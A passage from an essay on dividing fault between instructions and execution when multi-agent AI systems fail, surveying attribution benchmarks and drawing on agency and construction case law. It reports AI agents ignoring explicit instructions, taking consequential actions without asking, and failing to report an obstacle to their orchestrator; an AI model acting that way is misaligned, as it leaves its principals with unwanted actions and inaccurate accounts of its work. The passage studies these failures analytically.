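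*ToMAS* (2026) takes MAST to show that most failures come from defects of specification and coordination, not from weak models. MAST's groups do not support the further conclusion that most failures come from bad instructions. The system design group includes agents that ignored an explicit instruction, a fault of execution that accounts for 11.8% of failures. The coordination group includes agents that went ahead despite an ambiguity when they should have asked. These account for another 6.8%, though whoever wrote the ambiguous message may share the fault.

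Failure types also tend to overlap. *The Calamity Club* involved both a wrong instruction and an unreported obstacle, and a scheme with one label per failure would record only one of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels.

### Three experts and 289 runs

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the experts don't have to agree. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 runs on the same kinds of questions as Who&When. Of these, 169 come from Magentic-One and average 33 steps, and 120 come from generated teams and average eight.

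After interviews and a trial, the group hired three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Each expert worked through every run alone and marked each step as right or wrong. For each wrong step, the expert also had to explain the error and describe what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

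The experts disagreed mainly because they had different ideas of the correct course, according to In and colleagues. In one of their illustrations, a team of agents can start either by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expects a web search marks the first line of code as the mistake, while another who thinks code was a sensible way to begin sees nothing wrong until later. They agree about what the agents did, but they judge the steps against different ideas of what a competent team would have done.

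The same thing can happen with Dana's flight. A reviewer who thinks a booking agent should confirm the arrival time before paying will flag the purchase, while one who thinks it should just carry out a clear order will flag the message that dropped the hour. Studying the log further won't settle this, because the reviewers disagree about how much a delegate owes its delegator. It would help if they wrote down what should have happened before deciding which step was at fault. The MP-Bench experts did roughly this when they had to describe an "ideal action".

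The 56.1% figure comes from experts who marked every wrong step, so it does not mean that they blamed different agents in 56% of runs. Their written guide asked whether each action was "correct" or "incorrect", and an action can be incorrect without causing the failure. One strict expert who flagged many small slips would raise the figure considerably. The experts may also have lacked some of the inputs that Chen and colleagues found so useful. On TraceElephant, where experts had full records and looked for a single decisive step, their independent first answers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

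### Did the earlier benchmark underrate the models?

In and colleagues argue that models looked bad at failure attribution in 2025 because the evaluation was biased, not because they lacked the ability. To support this, they ran each model three times on every log, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared that ranking with the experts' ranking. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for ranking highest the steps that all three experts flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built runs and 0.79 on the generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking.

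Their argument has some merit. GPT-4.1, an older model, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the hand-built runs, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A judge also deserves some credit for naming a step that two out of three experts would have flagged, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer may give it none.

But the two benchmarks set different tasks. Who&When tests whether a model can identify the one mistake that made the run fail, whereas a model can do well on MP-Bench by spotting plenty of real mistakes without knowing which was decisive. CHIEF and EMFA also raised step accuracy on the hand-built runs from 9% to about 30%, measured against the same single labels that In and colleagues criticise. If those labels had been mostly arbitrary, no method could have become so much better at matching them. So the low scores of 2025 were due in good part to crude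 methods, and in some cases to missing inputs. In and colleagues compare across benchmarks, but a cleaner test would score the same answers on the same runs both ways. Their claim looks about half right, because single labels are unfair on contested runs but the judges of 2025 were also bad at finding the step.

They do usefully suggest ranking steps by how many reviewers flagged them. A step that every reviewer flags is a reasonable place to assign fault. If only one reviewer flags a step, it is worth asking why before acting on that flag.

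### Delegates that only followed orders

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge failures and instructs it not to name an agent that merely did what a faulty agent told it to do, unless something the agent did itself also contributed to the failure. The judge takes 14 types of error in turn and decides whether the log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that an error of that type occurred. It names the agents responsible only when the log supports the claim.

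This would excuse the executor that looked up a song because its orchestrator asked about one, but probably not the one that guessed 1913. However, a delegate that carries out a bad instruction nearly always helps cause the failure, so a judge that takes "contributed" literally would almost never excuse it. The rule only works if "contributed" means that the delegate did something a competent delegate would not have done, and the judge has to decide for itself what a competent delegate would do.

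VerifyMAS's list of errors largely follows MAST's numbering but defines type 2.2 differently. In MAST, as *Think Locally, Explain Globally* describes it, type 2.2 is an agent failing to ask for clarification, whereas in VerifyMAS it is an agent making a request unclear for others. If one agent writes a vague request and another guesses what it means, the error is the delegate's under MAST and the delegator's under VerifyMAS, so statistics on type 2.2 from the two may not be comparable.

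CHIEF has a more specific rule for runs that get stuck in a loop, where a planner keeps sending an executor to do something that does not work. Wang and colleagues blame the planner if it repeats essentially the same command despite clear signs of failure. They blame the executor if it still fails after the planner suggests sensible changes, such as a different tool.

CHIEF's rule is close to how one might judge a manager and an employee, and a reader can check it against the log. But it depends on the planner receiving the signs of failure. When a website blocked the Bochum executor and the executor did not report it, the orchestrator repeated its request because it had no information about what was wrong. Neither half of the rule fits that case. The rule is also of little use when the agents act once and stop, as in most bookings and payments.

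The opening example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether the instruction or its execution was at fault. The task required a place within a five-minute walk, and the web agent ignored the limit. In the caption, they write that the orchestrator had marked the limit and the web agent overlooked it, but in the text, that it is unclear whether the orchestrator left something out or the web agent was negligent.

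### Judging a failure by what the user expected

All of these schemes start from a task with a correct answer. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a failure as behaviour that departs from how the user who delegated the task expected an agent to do the work. An agent can therefore reach the right result and still fail, for instance by rewriting a document it was only supposed to comment on.

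The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 6,623 reports of such failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories in a scheme called MANDATE. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Agents that ignored an explicit instruction made up 13.0%, and those that strayed from an agreed plan or the expected way of working 11.5%. Complaints that an agent had done something consequential without asking were over three times as common as complaints that it had asked needlessly.

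All 23 categories describe something the agent did, and none covers a user's poor instructions, although the researchers acknowledge that people delegate in vague terms and can hardly avoid doing so. If Dana posted about her flight, MANDATE would probably classify it as an agent's failure, whatever she had or hadn't said about the meeting. The scheme is therefore good for finding what annoys people, but poor for dividing fault. Failing to meet an expectation that the user never expressed and the agent couldn't have guessed may disappoint the user, but it isn't necessarily a fault.

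The counts don't show how often each failure happens, either. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, and the share who had encountered each kind was unrelated to its frequency on Reddit. The users tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. This is a problem for the rest of the field, because a failure has to be noticed before anyone can investigate it.

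### Correcting one side and running the task again

If the system still exists, investigators can sometimes test what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They can correct the instruction and run the task again with the same delegate, then restore the original instruction and run the task with a more careful delegate.

If only the clear instruction helps, the original instruction was at fault, at least with that delegate. If only the careful delegate helps, the execution was at fault. Often either change helps, because a careful delegate can make up for a poor instruction and a clear instruction leaves a careless delegate less room to go wrong. Occasionally neither change helps alone but the two together do, so someone who tried each separately would wrongly conclude that neither the instruction nor the execution was at fault.

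*DoVer* (2025) builds a debugging method on this idea. The method forms a hypothesis about where a run went wrong, makes a change there and checks whether the run improves. The tests covered web searches and mathematics problems.

A rerun can also be inconclusive. Suppose someone corrects the instruction, but the delegate ignores the correction and fails exactly as before. The original instruction may still have been at fault, because the correction had no effect on what the delegate did. Ignoring a clear instruction is the delegate's fault, but it is a separate lapse from the one under investigation. Investigators therefore need to check whether the agents carried out the change before drawing any conclusion from the result. DoVer uses a language model for this check, which may introduce errors.

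It is unclear how much reruns add to careful reading. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun systems from the suspicious step. Its accuracy at naming the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, while its accuracy at naming the agent hardly changed. A method called FAMAS, which compares many repeats of the same task, found the right step in 41% of the hand-built Who&When runs. This was the highest figure in Wang and colleagues' comparison, though FAMAS had access to the correct answers. On the generated systems it found the right step in 24% of runs, less than half CHIEF's score under the same conditions. FAMAS also used about 430,000 tokens per hand-built failure, roughly eight times as many as CHIEF.

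### Dividing a failure between two repairs

One rerun proves very little, since an agent may act differently the next time even if nothing has changed. A failure rate over many runs is more useful. Suppose a tester recreates Dana's booking in a simulated ticketing system and runs each arrangement a hundred times. A run fails if Dana would miss her meeting.

The original instruction is "arrival on or before 12 March, lowest fare". The clear version adds that the traveller must land before 07:00 that day. The careful delegate asks for the latest acceptable arrival time before it pays, and sends the question back up the chain to the assistant that has her calendar.

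| | Original delegate | Careful delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Clear instruction | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The clear instruction alone cuts the failure rate from 0.90 to 0.10, a gain of 0.80. The careful delegate alone cuts it to 0.20, a gain of 0.70. These gains can't be treated as separate shares of responsibility, because they add up to 1.50, while making both repairs gains only 0.85. Most of the failures are ones that either repair would have prevented, so adding the two gains counts them twice.

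The order of the repairs decides who gets the credit for that overlap. If the tester corrects the instruction first, it gains 0.80, and the careful delegate then adds only 0.05, by reducing the rate from 0.10 to 0.05. If the tester replaces the delegate first, that gains 0.70, and the clear instruction adds 0.15, by reducing the rate from 0.20 to 0.05. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the average over both:

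- Instruction: (0.80 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.475
- Execution: (0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.375

These do add up to 0.85. About 56% of the avoidable failure rate goes to the instruction and 44% to the execution. The last 0.05 remains after both repairs, so it goes to neither.

By contrast, a rule that names a single step would pick the instruction, whether it looks for the earliest decisive error or for the step whose correction helps most. Either version would assign no fault to the booking AI, though replacing it would have prevented most of the failures.

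However, these numbers are partly subjective, because the tester has to choose the careful delegate. Suppose the replacement is only slightly more careful, so the failure rate with the original instruction falls to 0.60 instead of 0.20, and the other three figures stay the same. The instruction's share rises to 0.675 and the execution's falls to 0.175, even though Dana's actual booking is the same, because the tester has lowered the standard for the delegate. A less detailed "clear" instruction would shift the shares the other way. A fair test should therefore use a competent delegate and a competent instruction, not the best imaginable ones.

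With ten runs in each arrangement, failure rates of 0.10 and 0.20 differ by only one failure, which could easily be luck. Even exact figures would measure cause, not fault, although they look like the percentages courts sometimes use to divide a loss between two careless parties.

### Asking many delegates what the instruction means

Reruns show which change prevents the failure, but they don't directly show whether the delegate read the instruction in an unusual way. To test this, a tester can give the same instruction to many fresh delegates, ask each to restate the task before acting, and count how many give each reading. Each delegate should have the information that the original one had and no hint that anything went wrong. Pu and colleagues used a similar method in their experiment with deleted details, but they counted successes instead of readings.

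Suppose a hundred fresh delegates receive the booking instruction. If 85 of them take any hour on Friday to be acceptable, the original booking AI read it as most others would, and the sender should have expected that. If 90 stop to ask about the hour, the original looks careless. If the readings split fairly evenly, the instruction is probably ambiguous, and it would be unfair to blame a delegate merely for choosing the reading the sender didn't intend. The test is easy to run because the delegates only have to restate the task, not book anything.

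A hundred copies of one model do not give a hundred independent readings. In and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model disagreed with one another much less than different models did. At Bochum, Claude was wrong every time it said what kind of work a 2026 title was, so a hundred copies might have agreed on a wrong answer. If the copies all share a misreading, the count is evidence of that model's habit and tells us little about the instruction. Readers from several makers are better. When In and colleagues combined judges from different model families, scores on the hand-built runs rose from about 0.44 to as much as 0.50. But models from different companies can also share habits, so it would be sensible to include some people.

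Both tests also become harder to run as time passes. By the time a dispute arises, the company may have updated or withdrawn the model, and the web pages and fares it used will have changed. If a newer model reads the instruction correctly, that doesn't prove the old one should have. Anyone who expects to need such tests should record the exact model version and keep a copy of everything the delegate received.

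Often the person with the complaint cannot run the delegate. Dana's assistant can reach the booking company's AI only through its ordinary service and can't restart it halfway through a purchase. *DoVer* acknowledges that closed systems like this would need extra equipment for recording and intervention, and adding restart points took considerable engineering even in systems the researchers could open up. The booking company could run the tests itself, but it would have an interest in the result. An outsider could send the same instruction through the public service many times, provided the service has a test mode that sells no tickets.

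Finally, a common reading isn't always a reasonable one. If 85 delegates out of a hundred would book a flight that lands at 23:35 without mentioning the hour, that may only mean most booking agents are careless. An uncommon reading can also be reasonable, since a delegate that knew about the 9 a.m. meeting would have had good reason to reject the reading the 85 chose. Counting shows what delegates usually do with a deadline that names a day without an hour, but someone still has to decide what a competent delegate should do.

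## A sugar order to Mauritius: the agent who reads an unclear order reasonably

Courts have long had to decide what a competent delegate should do with an unclear order. In the leading English case, *Ireland v Livingston* (House of Lords, 1872), a Liverpool merchant named Joseph Livingston had asked a firm in Mauritius to buy and ship him 500 tons of sugar. He set a top price to cover the sugar, freight and insurance, and added that 50 tons more or less was "of no moment" if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm sent 400 tons, and he refused to take it.

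The firm was legally Livingston's agent, so the dispute was about whether he had authorised what it did. Livingston read the order as a request for a single cargo. On that reading, the 50-ton allowance was there to fit the cargo to a ship, and it would have been pointless if the agents could send any quantity they liked. Four hundred tons was 50 less than the smallest cargo he had agreed to take. The agents read the order as a request for up to about 500 tons at his price, which they could buy and ship in parts as they found sugar and space. On their reading, shipping 400 tons was a proper way to carry out most of the order.

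The Court of Queen's Bench agreed with the agents, but the next court up, the Exchequer Chamber, agreed with Livingston. The House of Lords heard argument in June 1871, took advice from a panel of senior judges, and found for the agents the following April. The disagreement among the courts over one short order is decent evidence that an honest merchant could have read it either way.

The Lords therefore did not need to decide which reading was better. Under the rule lawyers take from the case, if an order can fairly be read in two ways and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal cannot reject the result by showing that he meant the other. This rule can determine who bears the loss without a finding that anyone was at fault. Livingston carried the risk that the order was unclear because he chose the words, and nobody had to prove that he wrote them carelessly.

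The rule protects agents but not sellers. A seller who promises 500 tons and delivers 400 has broken the promise, even if the mistake was honest. Mr Justice Blackburn, one of the advising judges, observed that a merchant who ships goods is often an agent who merely accepts an order for them. *Vaitalingham v Holland Colombo Trading Society*, a later dispute over imported cement, quoted this passage.

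An agent's reading of an order can also commit the principal to outsiders. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a case from Ceylon in 1921, a London merchant telegraphed his agent in the East, Gordon Bonas, asking him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. Bonas thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, and he did. The court held the merchant to the purchase because the telegram could fairly be read the way Bonas read it.

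### A cheque for $551.60

American courts follow much the same rule, and many take its wording from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and professors of the American Law Institute. Under the first Restatement, an agent has authority to do something if the principal's words or conduct, "reasonably interpreted", lead the agent to believe that the principal wants it done. An agent who follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of ambiguous instructions is not liable to the principal. The third Restatement, from 2006, keeps this test and adds that if the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs.

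In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), the Supreme Court of Colorado applied the first Restatement to a mortgage. A Wyoming lender had agreed to lend May Ball $3,000 on her property, and its Colorado agent, B. T. Smith, had to use part of the loan to clear the property's taxes. Ball owed overdue taxes and "improvement assessments", her share of the cost of paving and a storm sewer, which she could pay off in instalments. In its first letter, the lender required her to pay about $500 of "City improvement taxes" and half of the general tax for 1930.

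Smith wrote back that he would take care of the unpaid taxes and of all special assessments "that fall due during the year 1931". He had already told the lender's agent in Denver something similar. Smith was restating the task, and the lender did not correct him. In September the lender sent a cheque for $551.60, expecting it to cover the improvement taxes in full and the overdue taxes of $114.90. Smith paid only the current instalments of the assessments. After Ball defaulted, the lender sued Smith over the rest.

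The court decided for Smith. It found the lender's letters confused and thought his reading reasonable because people in Colorado did not usually pay instalments early. He had also stated that reading plainly, more than once.

The result is defensible, but the figures suggest that the lender's final instruction was clearer than the court believed.

| | Balances the lender had seen | What Smith paid |
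|---|---|---|
| Paving | $345.84 | $121.73 |
| Storm sewer | $90.86 | $14.51 |
| Overdue taxes | $114.90 | $421.72 |
| Total | $551.60 | $557.96 |

The balances add up to the exact amount of the cheque, so the lender almost certainly meant Smith to pay both assessments in full. But it misjudged the cost of clearing the overdue taxes. Someone had bought Ball's tax debt at a public sale for $114.90, and clearing it now also meant paying interest, penalties and three later years of taxes. The instruction was therefore fairly clear, but Smith could not carry it out with the money provided.

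A careful agent would have told the lender that the cheque was about $300 short before deciding which debts to leave unpaid. But the lender had months to object to Smith's account of the task and never did. The Supreme Court of Colorado put the whole loss on the lender, although either side could have prevented it with one more letter.

### What makes a reading reasonable

An agent must read an order in a way its words allow. In *Bertram v Godfray* (1830), an agent had agreed to sell some stock when the price stood at "85 or over". The court held that he had to sell as soon as it reached 85 and could not wait for a higher price. The order did not leave him that choice, even if he thought waiting would serve the client better.

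*Boden v French* (1851) shows how broadly a court may read an unclear order. The principal wanted a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, "net cash". The agent sold at 15 shillings and sixpence and gave the buyer two months to pay. The court accepted that "cash" could mean a price worth 15 shillings after an allowance for interest, though many people would take the word to rule out credit altogether. The extra sixpence was over 3% for two months, so the principal still got roughly the return he had asked for.

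Trade custom often decides between two possible meanings, as it helped do for Smith. But a custom can be too unreasonable to impose on someone who has never heard of it. At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, a broker collecting money for a client could settle the claim by having the insurer cancel a debt the broker owed, and brokers and insurers treated this as payment. English courts held that this bound a client who knew of the custom but not one who didn't, because that client had lost the money.

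Earlier dealings are evidence of what the parties expect from each other, but they can support conflicting readings. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, the London merchant had made all his previous contracts with the Colombo seller directly, which suggests that Bonas's role was to pass on messages. But the seller had since written that he would make future offers through Bonas, who was better placed to find ships, and the merchant had a copy of that letter. After the letter, a telegraphed request for Bonas to get an offer renewed could more easily mean that he should also close the deal.

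What the agent knew at the time also matters. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a case in the Superior Court of New York City, the English owner of a ship called the Lancing wanted an oil cargo for the East. His New York brokers cabled him an offer of 25 cents a case to Bombay, "sufficient cargo ballasting Calcutta 21 half". The owner thought this meant the ship would unload almost everything at Bombay and carry on to Calcutta only the cargo it needed as ballast, the weight that keeps a ship steady. But the brokers agreed to terms that let the charterers unload as few as 25,000 of about 90,000 cases at Bombay and send the rest to Calcutta at the lower rate.

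The owner later pointed out that the Lancing could use water as ballast. The court gave this no weight because the brokers had not known it when they made the contract. Whether an agent read an order reasonably depends on what the agent knew at the time.

The rule from the sugar case could not settle this dispute, because the brokers had written the unclear cable themselves. The Superior Court of New York City thought they would have been safe if the owner had written it. The owner wanted the court to apply the rule in reverse and read the words against the brokers, but the judges instead asked what the words would have meant in the contract itself. They found for the brokers, though they admitted the question was close. An agent who writes an unclear message cannot rely on having read it reasonably, so a delegate's proposal or question needs as much care as the original instruction.

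An agent's knowledge of the principal's aims can rule out a reading that the words allow. Suppose Livingston had told his agents that he had already resold the sugar as a single cargo of at least 450 tons. The order would still have been ambiguous, but no honest agent who remembered that remark could have thought 400 tons would do. Someone reviewing a log that contains only the final instruction can therefore mistake an unreasonable reading for a reasonable one.

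### When the agent has to ask

An agent who acts on one possible meaning of an unclear order can still be careless for not asking which meaning was intended. Lord Justice Robert Goff made this point in the Court of Appeal in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over payment for a shipment of cloves. An agent can normally expect to act on instructions without checking them first. But if an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", he thought "it may well be right" for the agent to ask the principal before acting, if there is time, especially with modern communications.

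Goff's cautious remark changes what counts as reasonable, though it does not require an agent to ask about every doubt. Under the sugar rule alone, an agent who noticed both meanings could safely pick one. After Goff's remark, the agent may also have to explain why it did not ask when it could have.

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) states the rule more firmly for banks, which act as their customers' agents when they make payments for them. Lord Leggatt, with whom the other four judges agreed, described a bank's duty of care as a duty to interpret the customer's instructions, find out what they are and act on them. He confirmed that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an unclear instruction does not break the contract. But a bank that pays on a patently ambiguous instruction without trying to clarify it acts both carelessly and outside its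 authority.

If a bank acts outside its authority, it cannot charge the payment to the customer's account. Lord Leggatt explained how this applies when a dishonest employee or other agent orders a payment in the customer's name. If the bank had good reason to suspect fraud and paid anyway, the customer can recover the payment without proving that a question would have exposed the fraud. He treated patently ambiguous orders as analogous, so the same should apply to them, and a bank that guesses could lose the money even if the customer's answer would not have clarified the order.

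The UK Supreme Court's decision did not depend on these remarks about ambiguity, because Fiona Philipp's instructions were clear. Fraudsters had persuaded her and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, supposedly to protect it. The bank telephoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The court rejected her later argument that the bank should have refused to pay because it had reason to suspect fraud. When a customer's own instruction is valid and clear, the bank must carry it out promptly, and its duty of care gives it no ground to question whether the payment is wise.

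The duty of care does apply when an instruction leaves the bank a choice. If the customer has named the account but not the method of transfer, the instruction is underspecified, and the bank can choose a method without asking as long as it uses reasonable care. If the bank can't tell which account the customer means, the instruction is ambiguous, and the bank should find out.

It can be hard to tell when an ambiguity is obvious enough that the agent must ask about it. In a case from the 1920s that Lord Leggatt discussed, a customer named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. Three appeal judges thought the bank should have asked him about the mismatch. The House of Lords accepted that the bank had to take reasonable care, but found that it had done so.

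Hilton's telegram looked complete when the bank received it. The ambiguity was latent and appeared only when somebody compared the telegram with the cheque, but this happened before the bank paid. A sensible duty to ask also has to cover ambiguities that appear after an order arrives but before it is carried out, as when an agent's search turns up two Hotel Centrals.

There may also be times when an agent should not carry out a clear order literally. The UK Supreme Court took examples from an Australian judge. A carrier has orders to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. A security officer has orders to hand the wages to the paymaster, who has just told the officer that he plans to steal them. In both cases the agent knows something the principal doesn't, which would obviously change the order.

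Lord Leggatt left open how far this exception goes for banks, but said it only makes sense if the principal does not know the important fact. Philipp already knew the size and destination of her payments, so the bank had nothing to tell her about them. The executor that looked for a film called *The Calamity Club* and found a novel was closer to the carrier at the burning factory, because its orchestrator did not know the title was a novel's.

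Applying these rules to each handoff in turn tends to put the loss on the person who could have noticed the ambiguity, even if someone else made the purchase. If human agents had booked Dana's flight, the loss would probably fall on the assistant who should have asked her what "by Friday" meant, rather than on the clerk who bought the ticket. The law might treat software differently.

### Does the rule reward convenient readings?

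The obvious objection to the sugar rule is that it tempts agents to read a loose order in whatever way suits them. Agents on commission earn something by sending 400 tons and perhaps nothing by sending none, so they have a reason to look for a reading that lets the deal go ahead and call it reasonable afterwards. The principal, who may be thousands of miles away, has little chance of proving that the agent knew the order meant something else.

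The requirement of good faith deals with the worst cases. In the 1920s, Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques on his account, telling his bank that this power was "without restriction". Terrington used one of the cheques to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The words literally covered the purchase, but the House of Lords refused to read them that way. Viscount Sumner wrote that such trust would be "beyond the limits even of romance". As Lord Leggatt explains, an agent has authority only to act honestly and for the principal, whatever the document seems to allow.

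Requiring good faith gives less protection against an agent who sincerely believes the convenient reading, as people often do, and good faith is also difficult to test. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, Bonas never gave evidence, and the Chief Justice regretted his "want of principle" and disbelieved his account of a separate promise about freight. The court still held the merchant to Bonas's reading of the telegram. That is fair, since an unreliable man can honestly misread a message, but it suggests that the outcome often depends less on what the agent thought than on whether a sensible agent could have read the message that way.

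The duty to ask is therefore the better safeguard, because no one has to prove a motive. A court can tell from the words and the surrounding facts whether the ambiguity was visible, and from the dates whether the agent had time to ask. An agent who profits from one meaning has even more reason to ask before choosing it.

Principals may also favor the reading that suits them. If an agent had to guess the principal's private meaning correctly, a buyer could wait to see what happened to the price of sugar, then accept the 400 tons if it rose or claim he had always wanted a single larger cargo if it fell. The agent would carry the risk of a falling market without sharing in the gains from a rising one. The sugar rule prevents this by holding the principal to any fair meaning of his own words. He can usually avoid being held to a meaning he didn't intend by adding one more sentence to the order.

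An agent can also make it harder for either side to choose a convenient reading by stating its own before it acts. Smith did this, and the lender's silence counted against it. The High Court of Australia treated silence similarly in *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906). A New York paper company had an agreement with its Sydney agents that all contracts should "be submitted for approval". This could mean that the agents had no power to commit the company until it approved, or that they could make provisional contracts that stood unless it objected. The court thought the second reading was reasonable. If the customers had relied on that reading and the company had not objected within a reasonable time, a jury could treat its silence as consent.

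This works only if the principal is likely to notice what the agent has written. Smith's reading depended on the words "that fall due during the year 1931", near the end of a long sentence about other payments, and a busy clerk in Wyoming could easily have missed them. Smith would have had a much stronger case if he had written that he would leave most of the paving debt unpaid.

### Urgency and the cost of asking

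Let p be the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L the loss that a correct answer would prevent, and C the loss that asking would cause, including any harm from delay. The agent should ask if p × L is greater than C.

Suppose the agents in Mauritius had put the chance that Livingston wanted a single cargo at 30%, and expected a wrong guess to cost him £1,000. Asking him first would have saved him about £300 on average, before counting the cost of asking. If asking by letter took two months, and the delay would probably lose him a purchase worth £600 in profit, the agents should have gone ahead. If they could have sent a telegram for £5 and had an answer the next day, they should have asked. A guess about the same order can therefore be reasonable when letters go by ship and careless today, which is presumably why Goff mentioned modern communications.

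Courts consider similar factors, though they don't do this sum and the agent rarely knows the numbers. In a passage that Lord Leggatt quotes, Mr Justice Steyn listed factors that bear on when a bank should make inquiries: the amount involved, the need for a prompt transfer, any unusual features and the means available for asking. Lord Leggatt added that banks process a vast number of payments and that people expect them to do so quickly. A bank can easily telephone about one large transfer, but it would barely function if it called about every small oddity.

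The sum also shows why agents need a duty to ask and not just advice. The agent usually bears much of the burden of asking, since it spends the time and may lose its commission if the deal falls through, while the principal gets most of the benefit. An agent that considers only its own interests will therefore ask too seldom. The parties can change these incentives in their contract. Barclays's terms allowed it to decline an instruction that was not "complete or clear", so it could stop to check without risking a breach of contract.

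An agent that cannot get an unclear order clarified in time may still be able to take a step it can reverse, such as reserving a seat without paying for it, and tell the principal at once which meaning it has assumed. An agent that had this option but made a final purchase instead is much harder to defend.

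## A dry dock and its drawings: contract rules for faulty and unclear specifications

Livingston's agents in Mauritius were spending his money on his behalf, whereas a builder who agrees to put up a house for a fixed price acts for itself and keeps whatever it saves. If the result is bad, a court looks at what the builder and the owner promised each other. The owner's instructions still matter, because owners often give builders detailed plans that can be wrong.

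The leading American case on faulty plans is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). George B. Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock (a basin that is emptied so that people can work on a ship's hull) at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans required him to move a section of it and specified the new section's position, size and material. He built the new section as the plans showed, and the government accepted it.

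About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. Water backed up in the sewer, broke it in several places and flooded the excavation. This happened because a dam at least five feet high, inside a larger sewer that joined it elsewhere in the yard, was forcing most of the water into the smaller sewer. The government's drawings did not show the dam, and the officials in charge of the dock had never heard of it. They knew that the sewers had overflowed in earlier years, but nobody told Spearin. He had looked over the site and asked the yard's engineers about conditions, though not about flooding.

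Repairing the sewer would have cost about $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted the risk of another flood. The government insisted that he was responsible. After fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Secretary of the Navy cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court upheld an award to Spearin of $141,180.86, which covered the $60,000 profit he would have made and what he had spent beyond the government's payments.

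Justice Louis Brandeis began with the ordinary rule that a contractor working for a fixed price gets no extra money for unforeseen difficulties. If the soil under a new building sinks, for instance, the builder normally bears the cost. But a builder who has to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them. The government had prescribed the sewer in such detail that it had in effect promised that a sewer built that way would be adequate. Lawyers call such an unspoken promise an implied warranty.

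The contract also required Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until the government accepted it. Brandeis did not think these general clauses cancelled the warranty. They did not require Spearin to research the history of the neighbourhood or judge whether the plans would achieve their purpose. This seems fair, since a builder who had to redo the owner's engineering would charge for it, and the owner would pay for the same work twice.

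A party can break a warranty without being careless. Spearin would have had the same protection even if the officials had not known about the earlier overflows, though their silence looks like a lapse.

### Instructions that give a method and instructions that give a goal

Brandeis added that if the contract had not required Spearin to move the sewer, he might have borne the risk that the existing drains were inadequate. Later courts developed this point into a distinction between design and performance specifications. A design specification prescribes how to do the work and allows no departures, and whoever supplies it warrants that following it will produce an acceptable result. A performance specification states the result and leaves the method to the contractor, who is then responsible for that choice.

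The hospital foundations in the Court of Claims case *Simmons Company v. United States* (1969) were of the first kind. The government specified the concrete piles for the Chicago building down to how far each could sink under the last few hammer blows. Before the bidding, it deleted a requirement to drill out soil before driving the piles, a step meant to stop piles from pushing one another out of place. The original piles failed their load tests, so the government designed a replacement in equal detail. The contractor had driven 1,312 of the new piles under the main building when it noticed that some had shifted. It wrote at once to ask what to do, and the government told it to drive the remaining 366 in the same way.

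The repairs took months and included pushing 664 piles back into place. The Court of Claims awarded the contractor $480,956, with some delay costs still to be settled, because the contractor had followed the specifications like "a road map". The contractor had also reported the trouble promptly, and the government then chose to continue with a method it had good reason to doubt.

A dredging company, by contrast, lost its claim in *Stuyvesant Dredging Company v. the United States* (1987), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeal court that now hears most such disputes. The contract was to restore a shipping channel in Texas to its original dimensions by any method the company chose. The company planned to finish in 33 days but met dense material and needed 24 more. It blamed a table in the contract that gave average densities at six places. But the contract also warned that the averages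 were not limits and told bidders to look at the records of previous dredging, which showed much denser material. The company had not looked at them, and it had to bear the extra cost.

One contract can contain both kinds of specification. In the Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. Gsa* (2025), the contractor had to finish a government design that was about 30% complete and build a utilities plant. A drawing required the new foundation slab to match the existing ones, which were 18 inches thick, but the slab had to be 43 to 53 inches thick. The court treated the instruction to match as a design specification, even though the contract described the documents as "conceptual", and sent the claim back for reconsideration. The contractor also had to meet ventilation standards, and generators that complied were too big for the space. Those standards were a performance specification,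 so the contractor had to pay for the larger space.

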